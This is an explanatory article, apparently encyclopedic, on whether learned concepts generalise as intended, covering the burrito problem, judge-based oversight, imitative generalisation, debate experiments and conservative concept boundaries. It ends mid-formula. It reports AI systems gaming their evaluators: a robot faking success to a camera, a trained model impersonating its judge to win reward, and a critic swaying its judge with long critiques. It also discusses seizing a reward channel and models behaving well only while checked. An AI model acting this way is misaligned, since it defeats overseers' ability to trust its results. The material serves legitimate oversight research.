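# Whether a learned concept generalises as intended

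## Teaching a concept from examples

In concept learning, a machine learning system learns a category from examples that a teacher has sorted into members and non-members. A spam filter learns from emails that users have marked as spam or left alone, and an image classifier learns "cat" from pictures with and without cats. The teacher's examples never cover every case the system will later handle, and many rules fit the same examples, so the system may learn a rule that matches the teacher's on every example but differs on other cases. A system that only sorts things will then mislabel some of them, while one that makes or fetches things in the category will make or fetch the wrong things.

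Within AI safety, the question came up over task-directed AI, a system that carries out limited orders from people one at a time, such as "make a burrito" or "paint these cars pink". *Task-directed AGI*, a page on the explanatory website Arbital, defines a limited order as one that the system can finish with a bounded amount of effort and resources, and that does not score higher if the system keeps working on it once it is finished. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote many of Arbital's pages on AI alignment. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a task-directed system a genie, and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own.

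The argument for building genies first is that they might be easier to make safe. The user can answer questions before and during the job, and the designers can limit the system's powers to what the job needs. Describing one job well, even a hard one like curing cancer without killing the patients, may also be simpler than describing everything people value. Arbital estimates that this would only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued in the discussion there that a system that has to wait for a human at every medium-term or long-term decision would be at a large disadvantage to one that predicts what the human would say. That disagreement was never settled, but the problem of concepts arises in both designs, since each needs some way to tell a finished job from a botched one.

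Labelled examples are one way to teach a system a concept. Arbital's *Task identification problem* suggests that designers may need them because they may have to work with whatever internal representation of tasks the system has, and that representation may not accept instructions in words. Systems that do take instructions in English still depend on examples, because they had to learn what "burrito" covers from a finite number of uses of the word.

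A concept here is a rule that returns yes or no for each case. The glossary entry *concept 1* on the forum LessWrong calls this a membership predicate. Under this definition, a neural network has learned the concept "picture of a cat" if it can reliably separate pictures of cats from other pictures. The target concept is the category the teacher has in mind. The learned rule generalises as intended when it agrees with the target concept on new cases as well as on the training examples.

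### Seven numbers

Yudkowsky gives an example with whole numbers in Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*. A teacher has a set of numbers in mind and says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are in it and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. Yudkowsky lists four rules that fit all seven answers but soon give different answers for other numbers.

| Rule | 9 | 17 | 23 | −1 | Numbers from 1 to 1000 that it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
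| All odd numbers | yes | yes | yes | yes | 500 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | yes | yes | no | no | 9 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | no | yes | no | no | 7 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | no | no | no | no | 4 |

Each rule in the table after the first accepts only some of what the rule above it accepts. All four classify every training example correctly, so their accuracy on those examples can't be used to choose among them.

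Many concepts besides these four also fit the examples. A concept on the integers from 1 to 1000 is a list of 1000 yes-or-no labels, one per number, so there are 2^1000 possible concepts. The teacher's answers fix seven labels. The other 993 can take any values, so 2^993 concepts fit the answers, a number with 299 digits. Most of these have no pattern and nobody would think of them, but the examples do not rule them out. Counting how many of them include a new number doesn't help classify it either, because for any number the teacher did not mention, such as 7, exactly half include it.

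In their artificial intelligence textbook, Poole and Mackworth make the same count for any set of yes-or-no features and connect it with the no-free-lunch theorem (artint.info, *7.6 Limitations*). According to the theorem, among all the functions consistent with the training data, predictor A does better than predictor B on unseen cases for as many functions as B does better than A, even if B guesses at random. If every function were equally likely to be the true one, no learning method would beat any other.

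People and machines do learn, however. The textbook explanation is that the functions are not equally likely, because the world has regularities, and that a learner whose preferences happen to suit those regularities will do well. A preference among rules that fit the examples equally well is called an inductive bias, and recent theory has not removed the need for one. Solomonoff induction is an idealised method that considers every computable pattern and gives more weight to those with short descriptions. Some researchers have hoped that it would explain why deep neural networks generalise. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a paper on the method, argues that every learning method, including deep networks, must make restrictive assumptions, and that the useful question is which assumptions suit which kinds of data. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) is more optimistic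 about a general theory, but it also starts from the premise that logic alone forces no relation between the cases a learner has seen and those it has not.

The most common bias is to take the simplest rule that fits. For the seven numbers, Yudkowsky treats "all odd numbers" as the simple answer and the primes rule as slightly more complicated. Emma Borhanian, commenting on a later version of the example, wondered whether the primes rule was really simpler than a list of the four numbers, since a learner must first bring in the definition of a prime. She thought it would take more numbers than these to justify adding that definition. Poole and Mackworth show the problem more generally. They take three yes-or-no features, x, y and z, and recode them as three others that carry the same information: a is true when an odd number of x, y and z are true, b when exactly one of x and y is, and c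 when exactly one of y and z is. The rule "an odd number of x, y and z are true" needs a large decision tree in the old features, but in the new ones it is just a. Conversely, y becomes "an odd number of a, b and c are true". Which rule is simplest therefore depends on the language used to write the rules, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) counts the choice of language as part of the inductive bias.

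When a system extends seven examples to an eighth case, its answer depends partly on the examples and partly on its own inductive biases, but the teacher has normally inspected only the examples.

### The burrito problem

Yudkowsky's burrito problem has the same structure as the number example, but here a wrong guess can be harmful. The system is told to make a real burrito, not just something that looks like one, and it must be safe to eat. The teacher shows the system five burritos and five things that are not burritos. None of the ten contains botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism.

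Many rules fit all ten examples. One describes what the five burritos have in common without mentioning poison. Another adds "and contains no botulinum toxin". A learner that picks the simplest rule that separates the examples will leave out that clause, because it changes none of the ten answers, and will then classify a poisoned burrito the same way as any other.

Adding a burrito laced with botulinum toxin to the negative examples may not be enough. Yudkowsky argues that the learner may then exclude botulinum but still accept ricin. If it is shown ricin as well, it may still accept the radioactive isotope iodine-131. The teacher would have to think of every deadly property in advance and supply an example of each. At the other extreme, the rule "only these five exact arrangements of molecules" excludes all poison but also excludes every new burrito, so the system could never carry out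 the order. The teacher wants a rule somewhere between these extremes, but the ten examples do not determine which one.

Here, freedom from toxin is an unseen dimension, meaning a property that had the same value in every training example. The examples therefore give no information about whether it matters. A real burrito has many such properties. All ten items may have been at room temperature, on the same make of plate, under the same lamp. The teacher cares about very few of these properties, and the labels do not show which ones. Experiments are needed to find out how learners treat properties that never varied.

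An example of a burrito also differs from the burrito itself. A system that learns through a camera receives an array of pixels and has no direct access to the object, as Yudkowsky (2016) points out for strawberries in *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*. Two burritos can produce the same image when only one of them is poisonous. The teacher means the labels to apply to the objects that caused the images, but a rule about images alone fits the examples just as well.

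On Arbital, Christiano recounts a small real case of this, which he heard from the roboticist Chelsea Finn. Her team had a robot learn a task from demonstrations, probably putting a block into a slot. They trained it to recognise success and then to do something that it would recognise as success. The robot moved the block to a spot where it seemed, from the cameras' angle, to be in the slot, though it was far away. Christiano believed that the team then added the positions of the robot's joints to its inputs, and that this fixed the problem. He noted that the case does not show the full difficulty. It does show that, even in an ordinary task, a rule can fit its examples but fail to match the intended concept as soon as a machine starts acting on it.

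### New cases of the old kind, and new cases of a new kind

The standard way to check a learned rule is a held-out test, in which the teacher keeps some labelled examples out of training and then tests how the rule classifies them. This works well if the held-out examples come from the same source as the cases the rule will later be used on. A rule that misclassifies one in ten cases from that source has a 0.9^50 chance, or about one in two hundred, of classifying fifty independent test cases correctly. More test cases reduce the uncertainty further, and the teacher doesn't need to understand how the rule works internally.

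That calculation depends entirely on the common source. Suppose the teacher in the number example tests with numbers drawn from 3 to 20. A test on 9 or 15 will separate "odd numbers from 3 to 19" from the primes rule, but no number in that range will separate the first rule from "all odd numbers", because the two agree throughout the range. After a million such tests, the teacher would know no more than before about 23, or about −1 and 9^999, the outlying cases that Yudkowsky mentions. Those cases are out of distribution, meaning they are unlike the cases the training examples were drawn from. Cases of the familiar kind are in distribution.

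*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a 2016 MIRI research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, repeats a story from the machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich. His laboratory had prepared microscope slides of different kinds of bugs on different days, and a classifier learned to tell the bugs apart with remarkable accuracy. It was using the size of the air bubbles in the slides, which changed from day to day. The classifier would have passed a test on held-out slides from the same batches, because they would have had the same bubbles, but a slide made on another day would have exposed the problem.

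Taylor and colleagues add that the difference between old and new cases is not always accidental. Spammers rewrite their messages in response to filters, so a filter that worked well on last year's spam may not work on this year's. A task-directed AI also changes the source of the cases, because it makes the sixth burrito itself, whereas the first five came from a kitchen.

A learned rule can still work out of distribution. A burrito in blue foil is out of distribution if all the training burritos came in silver, and most learned rules would probably handle it correctly. But the held-out score does not measure this. It would be the same whether the rule later got blue foil right and poison wrong, or the reverse. How much that matters depends on how much harm a mistake would do. For sorting holiday photographs, good average performance on familiar cases is mostly enough. Taylor and colleagues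 are concerned with systems for which a single error could be catastrophic, and they ask for guarantees that after some period the system makes no significant mistakes at all.

### What belongs to the problem and what does not

In *Goal-concept identification*, Yudkowsky (2016) tries to isolate one of the many possible causes of a bad outcome from a task. His example is the order "give me a strawberry", where a plastic one will not do. The problem is to convey to the system the difference between edible strawberries and plastic ones, or between wholesome and poisonous ones. He sets aside whether the system will mug somebody to get the strawberry, what side effects its plan will have, and how to describe the whole of human value. He also sets aside philosophical puzzles about what "strawberry" ought to mean, and assumes that people are content with their own sense of the word as long as nobody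 is deliberately trying to fool them.

The same division appears in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), which uses the example of a system ordered to paint all the cars on Earth pink. One subproblem is identifying the goal. If the programmers hold a picture of a pink car up to a webcam and tell the system to "do this", the goal might be pink cars, more pink pixels on the webcam, or more people showing it pictures. The other subproblems concern how the system does the job. It should not paint everything in the world to be sure of covering every car, or run over pedestrians on its way to one. It should stop when someone presses the abort button, and it should not acquire more power than the painting requires.

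The line between the identification problem and side effects depends partly on how the task is worded. Poison in the burrito falls inside the identification problem because the target concept is "a burrito that is safe to eat". Yudkowsky lists poisonous paint on the cars with the pedestrians, as a side effect of how the system does the job. If the order had been for "cars with a safe coat of pink paint", the poisonous paint would have been part of the identification problem too. Including more in the concept can therefore shorten the list of side effects, but it makes the concept harder to teach.

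A commenter on Arbital doubted that the problem could be treated separately, because it would be hard even to tell which of these problems were real until someone described goals, concepts and the whole system more exactly. The reply was that a concept sorts states of the world into positive and negative instances, sharply or by degrees, and that a goal concept picks out the states an agent is trying to bring about. By that definition, teaching a goal concept is a special case of teaching a system what people want, limited to wants that seem simple, concern something local and raise no philosophical problems.

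Christiano disagreed about strategy. Commenting on the list of open problems, he said that most of the items would affect a user's judgement of a plan, so a system that learned to predict that judgement would learn to account for side effects and the other items along with the paint. He wanted to turn nearly everything into one learning problem and then find out by experiment which parts were hard. Yudkowsky expected some parts to be much harder to learn than others and wanted to work on those directly. Even under Christiano's approach, the system has to extend a limited set of human judgements to plans that no human has judged, which is the same problem as in the example of the seven numbers. Isolating the concept therefore loses little, and it gives an example small enough to argue about.

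### Where the problem was posed, and four answers

Yudkowsky posted the list of open problems on Arbital on 15 March 2016 and revised it on 14 April. His page on sensory data is also dated 14 April, and the strawberry page dates from the same weeks. The sharpest exchange took place in the comments, starting on 19 March. Four positions have come out of that exchange and related work.

Christiano (2016) said he felt hopeless about getting a system to extend "burrito" to new cases as intended. He preferred to define a burrito as whatever a judge would identify as one given enough time, where the judge is a process that people can actually run. Yudkowsky proposed that the system still learn from the examples but draw the concept narrowly, using a fairly simple rule that covers the examples and as little else as possible. Others would have the system notice when the examples support more than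 one plausible rule and ask the user to choose. Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* describes this approach, and Taylor and colleagues made it a research topic of its own. In a 2021 post, *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano reported that a large share of the optimists among machine-learning researchers expect some strategy to get sufficiently capable models to generalise as intended.

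## The view that a checkable judge should define the concept

Christiano proposed his judge in a comment on 19 March 2016 that distinguished two situations. In the first, which he felt hopeless about, the designers rely on the system to generalise as they intend. In the second, the judge's verdict defines the concept. The judge might be a person with a chemistry laboratory, and the designers hope only that the system makes no mistakes about that person's verdict.

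Suppose a system trained on ten labelled burritos makes an eleventh that contains ricin. The ten labels don't determine whether it fits the concept. If the judge is a laboratory whose verdict defines the concept, the designers can send it the burrito and get the right answer. The system may still predict the verdict wrongly, but the designers can discover the error, add the verdict to the training data and try again. They can also collect verdicts on each new kind of burrito the system makes, to keep the training data similar to the new cases.

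Christiano thought this removed the need for special work on narrow concepts. He pictured the system in a reinforcement learning game, where a learner tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and adjusts to get more. Here the reward is the judge's verdict. If the system estimates that a plain beef burrito has a 99% chance of passing and an experimental one has a 90% chance, it predicts more reward for the plain one. Any system able to learn the concept "definitely a burrito" could therefore do well by making only things that fit it, and the designers would not have to build in the caution.

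### Why a network may not extend a rule as a person would

In 2016 Christiano said only that his reasons for distrusting intended generalisation were not very straightforward, but in 2020 he set out one of them. A learner's inductive bias can be expressed as a prior, a probability for each rule before any data come in. When engineers fit a neural network, its prior is whatever the fitting procedure favours, which may be the network with the smallest weights, the one the optimiser finds most easily, or the one that performs best when random units are switched off during training. Christiano argued that none of these comes close to what a person would ideally believe after learning from the same data.

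*Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021), a post based on work with Christiano at OpenAI, illustrates the mismatch with dog breeds. In a set of labelled photographs, every husky is standing on snow. The system must then label new photographs, in which some of the huskies are on grass. One rule that fits the labelled set is "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf". Another is "if there are a lot of white pixels in the bottom half of the picture, it is a husky". Even people who have never heard of huskies find the pixel rule absurd, but Barnes expects that a network's prior does not favour the wolf rule over it.

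Bayes' rule explains why more photographs of the same kind would not help:

odds after the data = odds before the data × (probability of the labels under the wolf rule ÷ probability of the labels under the pixel rule)

Both rules predict the labels equally well, so the fraction in brackets is 1, and it stays 1 after a thousand more huskies on snow. The learner therefore ends with the same odds it started with. This is a thought experiment, and only real experiments can show which rule a real network would settle on, but the arithmetic holds for any learner that weighs rules this way.

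A theorem about universal priors offers a more reassuring but limited guarantee. A prior P is universal if, for every other computable prior Q, there is some constant c above zero such that P(x) > c·Q(x) for every possible body of data x. A learner with a universal prior therefore never does worse than a learner with another computable prior by more than a fixed factor, and with enough data the two will agree. Christiano replied that this is much less useful when data are limited, because the factor can be very large. The guarantee also covers only the data that arrive. If nobody supplies a labelled husky on grass, two learners can agree about every photograph they have received and still disagree about how to label one.

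He also worried that a learner with a poor prior might get its best predictions by finding a program that itself reasons about the world using a better prior. Such a program could have aims of its own. It might predict well for as long as people could check its predictions, and do something harmful once they couldn't.

### Learning the human prior

Christiano responded by trying to replace the network's prior with a human one. He called this "learning the prior", and Barnes calls it "imitative generalisation". Her simplified version, which uses the dog example, works as follows.

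1. The designers set out to find a text, z, that explains how to label the photographs. It might contain the wolf rule for huskies and a similar line for each other breed.
2. They ask people how plausible various texts are before seeing any data, and train a model, M_prior(z), to predict the logarithm of the probability that people give.
3. They show people a photograph x together with a text z, and ask how likely a label y is. They train another model, M_L(y|x,z), to predict the logarithm of the answer.
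4. They search for the text z* that makes M_prior(z) + Σ M_L(y|x,z) as large as possible, where the sum runs over all the labelled photographs.
5. They give z* to people, who use it to label a sample of the new photographs, including some of huskies on grass.
6. They train a final model on these human labels and use it to label the rest of the new photographs.

The quantity in step 4 is a log prior plus a log likelihood, so z* is the text that a person would find most probable if they could take in the whole labelled set. Suppose people give the wolf rule a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the pixel rule 1 in 10,000, and that a person following either rule would give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on each of 100 snowy huskies. In logarithms to base 10, the wolf rule scores −2 − 4.6 = −6.6 and the pixel rule −4 − 4.6 = −8.6. The wolf rule scores higher only because of the human prior.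 Evidence can outweigh that prior. If people had favoured the pixel rule by 100 to 1, three labelled huskies on grass would have been enough to put the wolf rule ahead, provided that a person following the pixel rule gave each of them only a 0.1 chance of being a husky.

The method relies heavily on a network, but people generalise from snow to grass when they apply z* in step 5. The final model learns from a random sample of the new photographs and then labels others from the same collection, so held-out tests are informative.

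Sanghyeon Seo, commenting on Barnes's post, gave a smaller example. In past wars, 50 soldiers beat 5 and 150 beat 15. Now 50 will face 10. Three explanations fit the past wars perfectly: the larger army wins, an even number beats an odd one, or an army wins when it is exactly ten times the size of the other. Only the first predicts a winner this time. The method would choose that explanation because it is the only one people don't find crazy.

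Barnes describes the scheme as more of a research proposal than an algorithm. Searching over long texts is hard, and the method assumes models that can imitate people well given plenty of examples. Richard Ngo objected in the comments that people are very bad at assigning prior probabilities even to simple statements, which he considers the main reason we need science. He also did not see, even in theory, how anyone could assign a probability to a long text whose many claims interact. Barnes replied that people only have to say whether a change to the text makes it more or less plausible, and that AI systems could help them. If people with that help came to think the network's prior was better than their own, they could adopt it.

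Ngo also asked how the scheme differed from training a system to predict the future and explain itself, with a penalty for explanations that seem suspicious. Barnes answered that such explanations need not match the reasoning that produced the prediction, whereas her scheme scores the text by how well people predict when they use it. Another commenter, David Krueger, suspected that the scheme amounted to asking a human to specify the task. Barnes replied that it was for cases where no human could read all the data and form a view.

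But z may have to be very long for those cases. Christiano imagined a library of facts and rules of thumb too large for anyone to read. Two AI systems would argue about what it implies, quoting short passages to a person who decides between them. At that scale, learning the prior also needs a judge, who has to assess arguments from systems that have read far more than the judge has.

### How far Christiano's pessimism extends

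Christiano used "hopeless" only to describe relying on a system to extend a concept as intended to cases its training did not cover. He thought networks did fine on average when training and test cases were random samples from the same source, though they might still fail in ways too rare to appear in training. He did not claim that a network would certainly get the husky on grass wrong.

He also called Yudkowsky's optimism about intended generalisation "defensible" and said that their main disagreement was probably about the judge. In 2020 he thought it unclear how serious the mismatch of priors would be in practice, but he saw a reasonable chance that it would cause trouble. He wanted a method that would work whatever future networks turned out to be like, and hoping for good generalisation does not meet that standard, even if the networks do generalise well.

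He also had limited confidence in the alternatives. He expected that people could build a good enough judge, but only after solving several big research problems. He was excited about learning the prior, but thought it very possible that it couldn't work, for fundamental philosophical reasons.

### How strong the judge has to be

Yudkowsky at first did not understand why anyone would find the judge easier, because generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed to him much simpler than defining an ideal criterion for burritos. That criterion would have to cover every poison people could detect with enough computing power. He thought it would probably need something like an ideal advisor theory, the philosophical idea that the right answer is whatever an improved and better-informed version of ourselves would recommend.

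Christiano asked only for a judge that somebody can run, which is much less demanding than requiring an ideal one. The drawback is that if the laboratory does not test for iodine-131, a burrito laced with it still counts as a burrito under this definition, and a system that serves one has made no mistake. The definition replaces the teacher's problem of listing every poison with the problem of building a judge that would find them.

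Christiano thought the dispute depended on how powerful such a judge must be. He agreed that a judge would seem very hard to build if it had to be extremely powerful, but he thought it probably needed to be only modestly more powerful than the system that makes the burritos. He took Yudkowsky to think it would need to be extremely powerful.

His argument for the modest requirement starts with how much computing the judge needs. If the judge examines a random 1% of burritos, and the producer can't tell in advance which ones, the producer has a reason to make every burrito well. If making a burrito takes one unit of computing and examining one takes 50, examinations add 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units per burrito on average. The designers therefore get a judge with 50 times the producer's resources while using about 50% more computing than production alone.

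Checking 1% of burritos protects people less well against rare disasters. Suppose that one burrito in a thousand is deadly and that the system makes 10,000. About ten are deadly, and the judge examines about 100. The chance that it examines none of the deadly ones is 0.999^100, or about 90%. Barnes accepts a similar limit for imitative generalisation, where rare failures remain a worry even if people can check any answer they choose. Examining every burrito would close this gap, but with a judge of that size, the total would rise from 1.5 to 51 units per burrito.

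Even a judge with far more resources may be open to deception. Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was assuming a burrito-rating machine that a system could not defeat by using poisons unknown to its builders or by seizing control of the reward channel. A system that seizes the channel gets its reward without making any burritos.

Christiano replied that the judge should assess each step of a plan before the system carries it out. The judge would then see a plan to tamper with the rating machine before any tampering took place. This alone does not deal with a plan whose text misleads the judge. Christiano also proposed that the judge inspect the computation that produced the plan and the training that produced that computation, and change the training if the computation is too hard to understand.

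Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains why a smarter judge may still not be enough. The judge's reward is an efficient estimate of how good an action really is, relative to the producer, if the producer can't foresee any error in it. In that case, the action with the highest reward is also the one the producer expects to be best. But a judge can know more than the producer about almost everything and still fail to meet this condition. Suppose a judge scores three burritos at 0.90, 0.92 and 0.95, and only the producer has noticed mould in the tub of beans used for the last one. A producer that seeks reward will serve that one. Christiano compared the problem to offence and defence, because the producer needs only one thought that the judge doesn't have.

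The LessWrong copy of the page, *informed oversight*, discusses Christiano's remedy of letting the judge see the producer's thought processes, so that the judge has all the producer's information. The drawback is that the judge must then understand something about how the producer's mind works, and a method that didn't require this would be better. Inspection may also miss some cases. A critic of the approach pointed out that the producer need not be thinking about the judge. Training rewards whatever scores well, so it may reinforce a line of thought on an unrelated subject that happens to trigger a flaw in the judge's evaluation, and an inspector looking for hostile intent would find none.

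Christiano accepted that handing the judge a burrito and asking for a verdict would not be enough. He expected that some strategy would let the judge win, and called finding that strategy the biggest open problem for his approach.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Most recent experiments give the judge a harder task than Christiano had in mind, because the judge is weaker than the producer instead of somewhat stronger. They often use debate, a method Christiano helped propose in 2018, in which AI systems argue for and against an answer and a judge decides. The researchers choose questions with known answers so they can count the judge's mistakes.

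In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a stronger model solve programming problems or visual logic puzzles and a weaker model judge whether each solution was correct. In the baseline, the stronger model argued for its own solution. In the debate version, a critic also said whether it agreed, and why. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

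| Stronger model / judge | Problems each solves alone | Change in judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B (code) | 74% / 65% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B (code) | 65% / 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B (code) | 68% / 59% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash (logic) | 63% / 13% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 (logic) | 61% / 29% | +15.7 |

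The two changes near zero were not statistically significant, and the gain for the largest Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The critic helped even when the gap in ability was wide. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles itself but became a much better judge of solutions to them. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and if the judge checks the critic's claims for itself. In the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, the gpt-oss judge did its own checking 67 to 82% of the time without a critic but only 16 to 31% of the time with one, tending instead to summarise the critic's opinion. With only five pairs of models, this explanation is still only a reasonable hypothesis.

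People may benefit more from a debate than some models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, and then to choose again after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a real improvement but still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. When people instead questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The researchers deliberately made the task hard by arranging for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general topic. AI judges weaker than the debaters gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%,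 though that fall was not statistically significant.

How large an ability gap a judge can bridge seems to depend heavily on the task. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured the gap on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about one game in eleven. They had models of varying ability play overseer and adversary in four games and fitted curves to the results. They then used the curves to calculate how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points in general ability, if people could use a chain of trusted models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one. The success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding hidden flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape by an AI system. Every step in such a chain has to succeed, so a chain of five steps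 that each succeed 90% of the time succeeds only 59% of the time.

Christiano's reinforcement learning game trains the producer to win the judge's approval, which none of these experiments did. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran such a game at Google DeepMind. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge didn't change during training, and its votes were the only measure of correctness in the producer's reward. The researchers kept the true answers out of the reward and used them to monitor training.

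Without a critic, the producer learned to fool the judge by adding comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge. About 90% of solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. Reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. This is close to what Yudkowsky had feared, and it happened in a domain where right and wrong answers are unusually clear.

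Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to also act as a critic, which earned more reward the lower the judge's confidence in the producer. The judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer, and the producer's accuracy held up. The producer's peak accuracy was 74.7%, against 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for correct answers, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference. The steadier accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because in a task with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop training before accuracy began to fall.

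The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques, which swayed the judge, and it soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They think that, with current models, a system trained by debate will learn to exploit the judge unless its designers impose limits like this.

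## The view that the concept should be drawn narrowly

Yudkowsky's proposal keeps the teacher's examples and uses no judge. It changes how the system chooses among the rules that fit the examples. Arbital defines a conservative concept boundary as one that is relatively simple and classifies as few things as possible as positive. For the seven numbers, this definition favours "odd numbers from 3 to 19" over "all odd numbers".

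The definition needs both simplicity and narrowness. A learner that selects only for simplicity produces a burrito rule that doesn't exclude poison, and one that selects only for narrowness produces a list of the five exact burritos. Taylor and colleagues make the same point with an imagined system that has scanned 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. Its simplest rule may accept extremely tiny screwdrivers, which are cheaper to produce, and its narrowest rule may accept nothing the system can build. They want it to make "a pretty average screwdriver".

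In the burrito problem, drawing the concept narrowly gives the learner a reason to exclude poisons that no example mentions. A conservative learner favours adding the clause "no botulinum toxin" even if no labelled example calls for it, because the clause shrinks the set of things the rule accepts. It more strongly favours a clause that allows only the kinds of ingredient found in the five burritos, which excludes botulinum toxin, ricin and iodine-131, along with poisons the teacher has never heard of. Yudkowsky hoped this would let the teacher rely less on negative examples and mainly show burritos that happen to be safe.

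He later put the idea more generally in a list of design principles for a limited AI. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* explains that he was writing the list for a work of fiction. According to the list, reposted as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, every part of the system that draws a boundary should rule things in instead of out.

### Putting a price on breadth

One way to make the proposal exact is to give each rule h that fits the examples a score, and to choose the rule with the lowest:

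score(h) = complexity(h) + λ × size(h)

Size is the share of all possible cases that the rule accepts, and λ sets the penalty on size. At λ = 0 the learner picks the simplest rule, and with a large enough λ it picks the bare list. What Yudkowsky wants requires a value somewhere in between, which the designers can't get from the formula.

Alex Turner proposed a version for image classifiers in *Open category classification*. His score adds a third term to size and complexity, for errors on the training data, so the classifier may misclassify a few odd examples if including them would stretch the boundary too far. As similar examples accumulate, the penalty for excluding them grows, and eventually the boundary expands to include them. A commenter considered multiplying size by complexity instead of adding them, then noticed that a classifier that accepted nothing would get a perfect score.

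A concept's size is easy to measure for some rules. If a decision tree accepts a grey pixel whenever its brightness is at least 200 on a scale from 0 to 255, it accepts 56 of 256 values, or 22%. Size is much harder to measure for a neural network that classifies photographs. Even a ten-by-ten-pixel colour image has 256^300 possible values, and random samples from that space look like static, so they reveal little about where the network's "cat" region ends. Turner suggested using another network to compress the images into a much shorter list of numbers and measuring the region there, though the computation needed still grows exponentially with the length of the list. He recommended trying the idea on an input space small enough for a program to count every case before trying the approximations. His post proposes a design for a conservative learner, but there is no result yet on whether it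 works.

Statisticians had been working on a closely related problem for decades. In one-class classification, a program learns a category from its members alone, usually to detect faults or outliers. *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification* (2010) traces the subject back to work on outliers in 1969 and describes minimum volume estimation as a favoured approach, in which the program looks for the smallest region that holds the data. A well-known 1999 method by Tax and Duin fits the smallest possible sphere around the examples. The sphere is a crude conservative concept, kept simple by allowing only spheres and narrow by minimising the radius.

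### Why a narrow rule may also be the more probable one

So far the preference for small rules is a precaution that the designers impose. Under one assumption about the examples, it also follows from probability theory. Tenenbaum's assumption, in *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning*, is that the teacher draws the positive examples at random from the concept itself. If the concept h has |h| members, each equally likely to come up, the probability of a particular sequence of n examples is

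P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)^n

for any h that contains them all, and zero for any other. Tenenbaum calls the result the size principle: smaller rules that fit become more probable than larger ones, by a factor that grows exponentially with n. The idea is the ordinary one of a suspicious coincidence. If the teacher had all the odd numbers up to 1000 in mind, it would be strange for four random picks to land below 20.

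Between 1 and 1000, the four rules include 500, 9, 7 and 4 numbers. The four positive examples therefore favour "odd numbers from 3 to 19" over "all odd numbers" by a factor of (500/9)^4, or about 9.5 million. The three negative examples can only eliminate rules that include them, and none of the four rules does.

The same formula also ranks the bare list above every other rule, but by much less: (7/4)^4, or about 9.4 to one, over the primes, and about 26 to one over the odd numbers from 3 to 19. The learner's prior has to outweigh these ratios but not the 9.5 million to one. A wide range of priors would do this. Suppose each limit in a rule makes it 1000 times less probable beforehand, because the limit could have been any number up to 1000, and "prime" is ten times less probable than "odd" as a starting idea. Suppose also that the bare list is one of the 41 billion possible sets of four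 numbers, all equally probable.

| Rule | Likelihood (all odd = 1) | Assumed prior (all odd = 1) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| All odd numbers | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd numbers from 3 to 19 | 9.5 million | 1 in 1 million | 9.5 |
| Primes from 3 to 19 | 26 million | 1 in 10 million | 2.6 |
| Only 3, 5, 13 and 19 | 244 million | 1 in 41 billion | 0.006 |

With these priors the learner favours the range of odd numbers over the broad rule, as Yudkowsky would like, but by less than ten to one. If the teacher had given only 3, 5 and 19, the learner would still favour the broad rule by about six to one. It would favour the primes if "odd" were less than 2.7 times as probable as "prime", so Borhanian's doubt about whether a learner should bring in primes this early concerns a single number in the table.

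Muggleton, in *Learning from Positive Data*, derived the general form of this trade for programs that learn logical rules. He began from the same two extremes. Any set of grammatical sentences fits both "every string of words is grammatical" and "only these sentences are", which is part of the reason that Gold concluded in 1967 that no learner can be sure of identifying a grammar exactly from positive examples alone. Muggleton asked for low error instead of exact identification, and obtained

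ln P(h | examples) = m ln(1/g(h)) − sz(h) + constant

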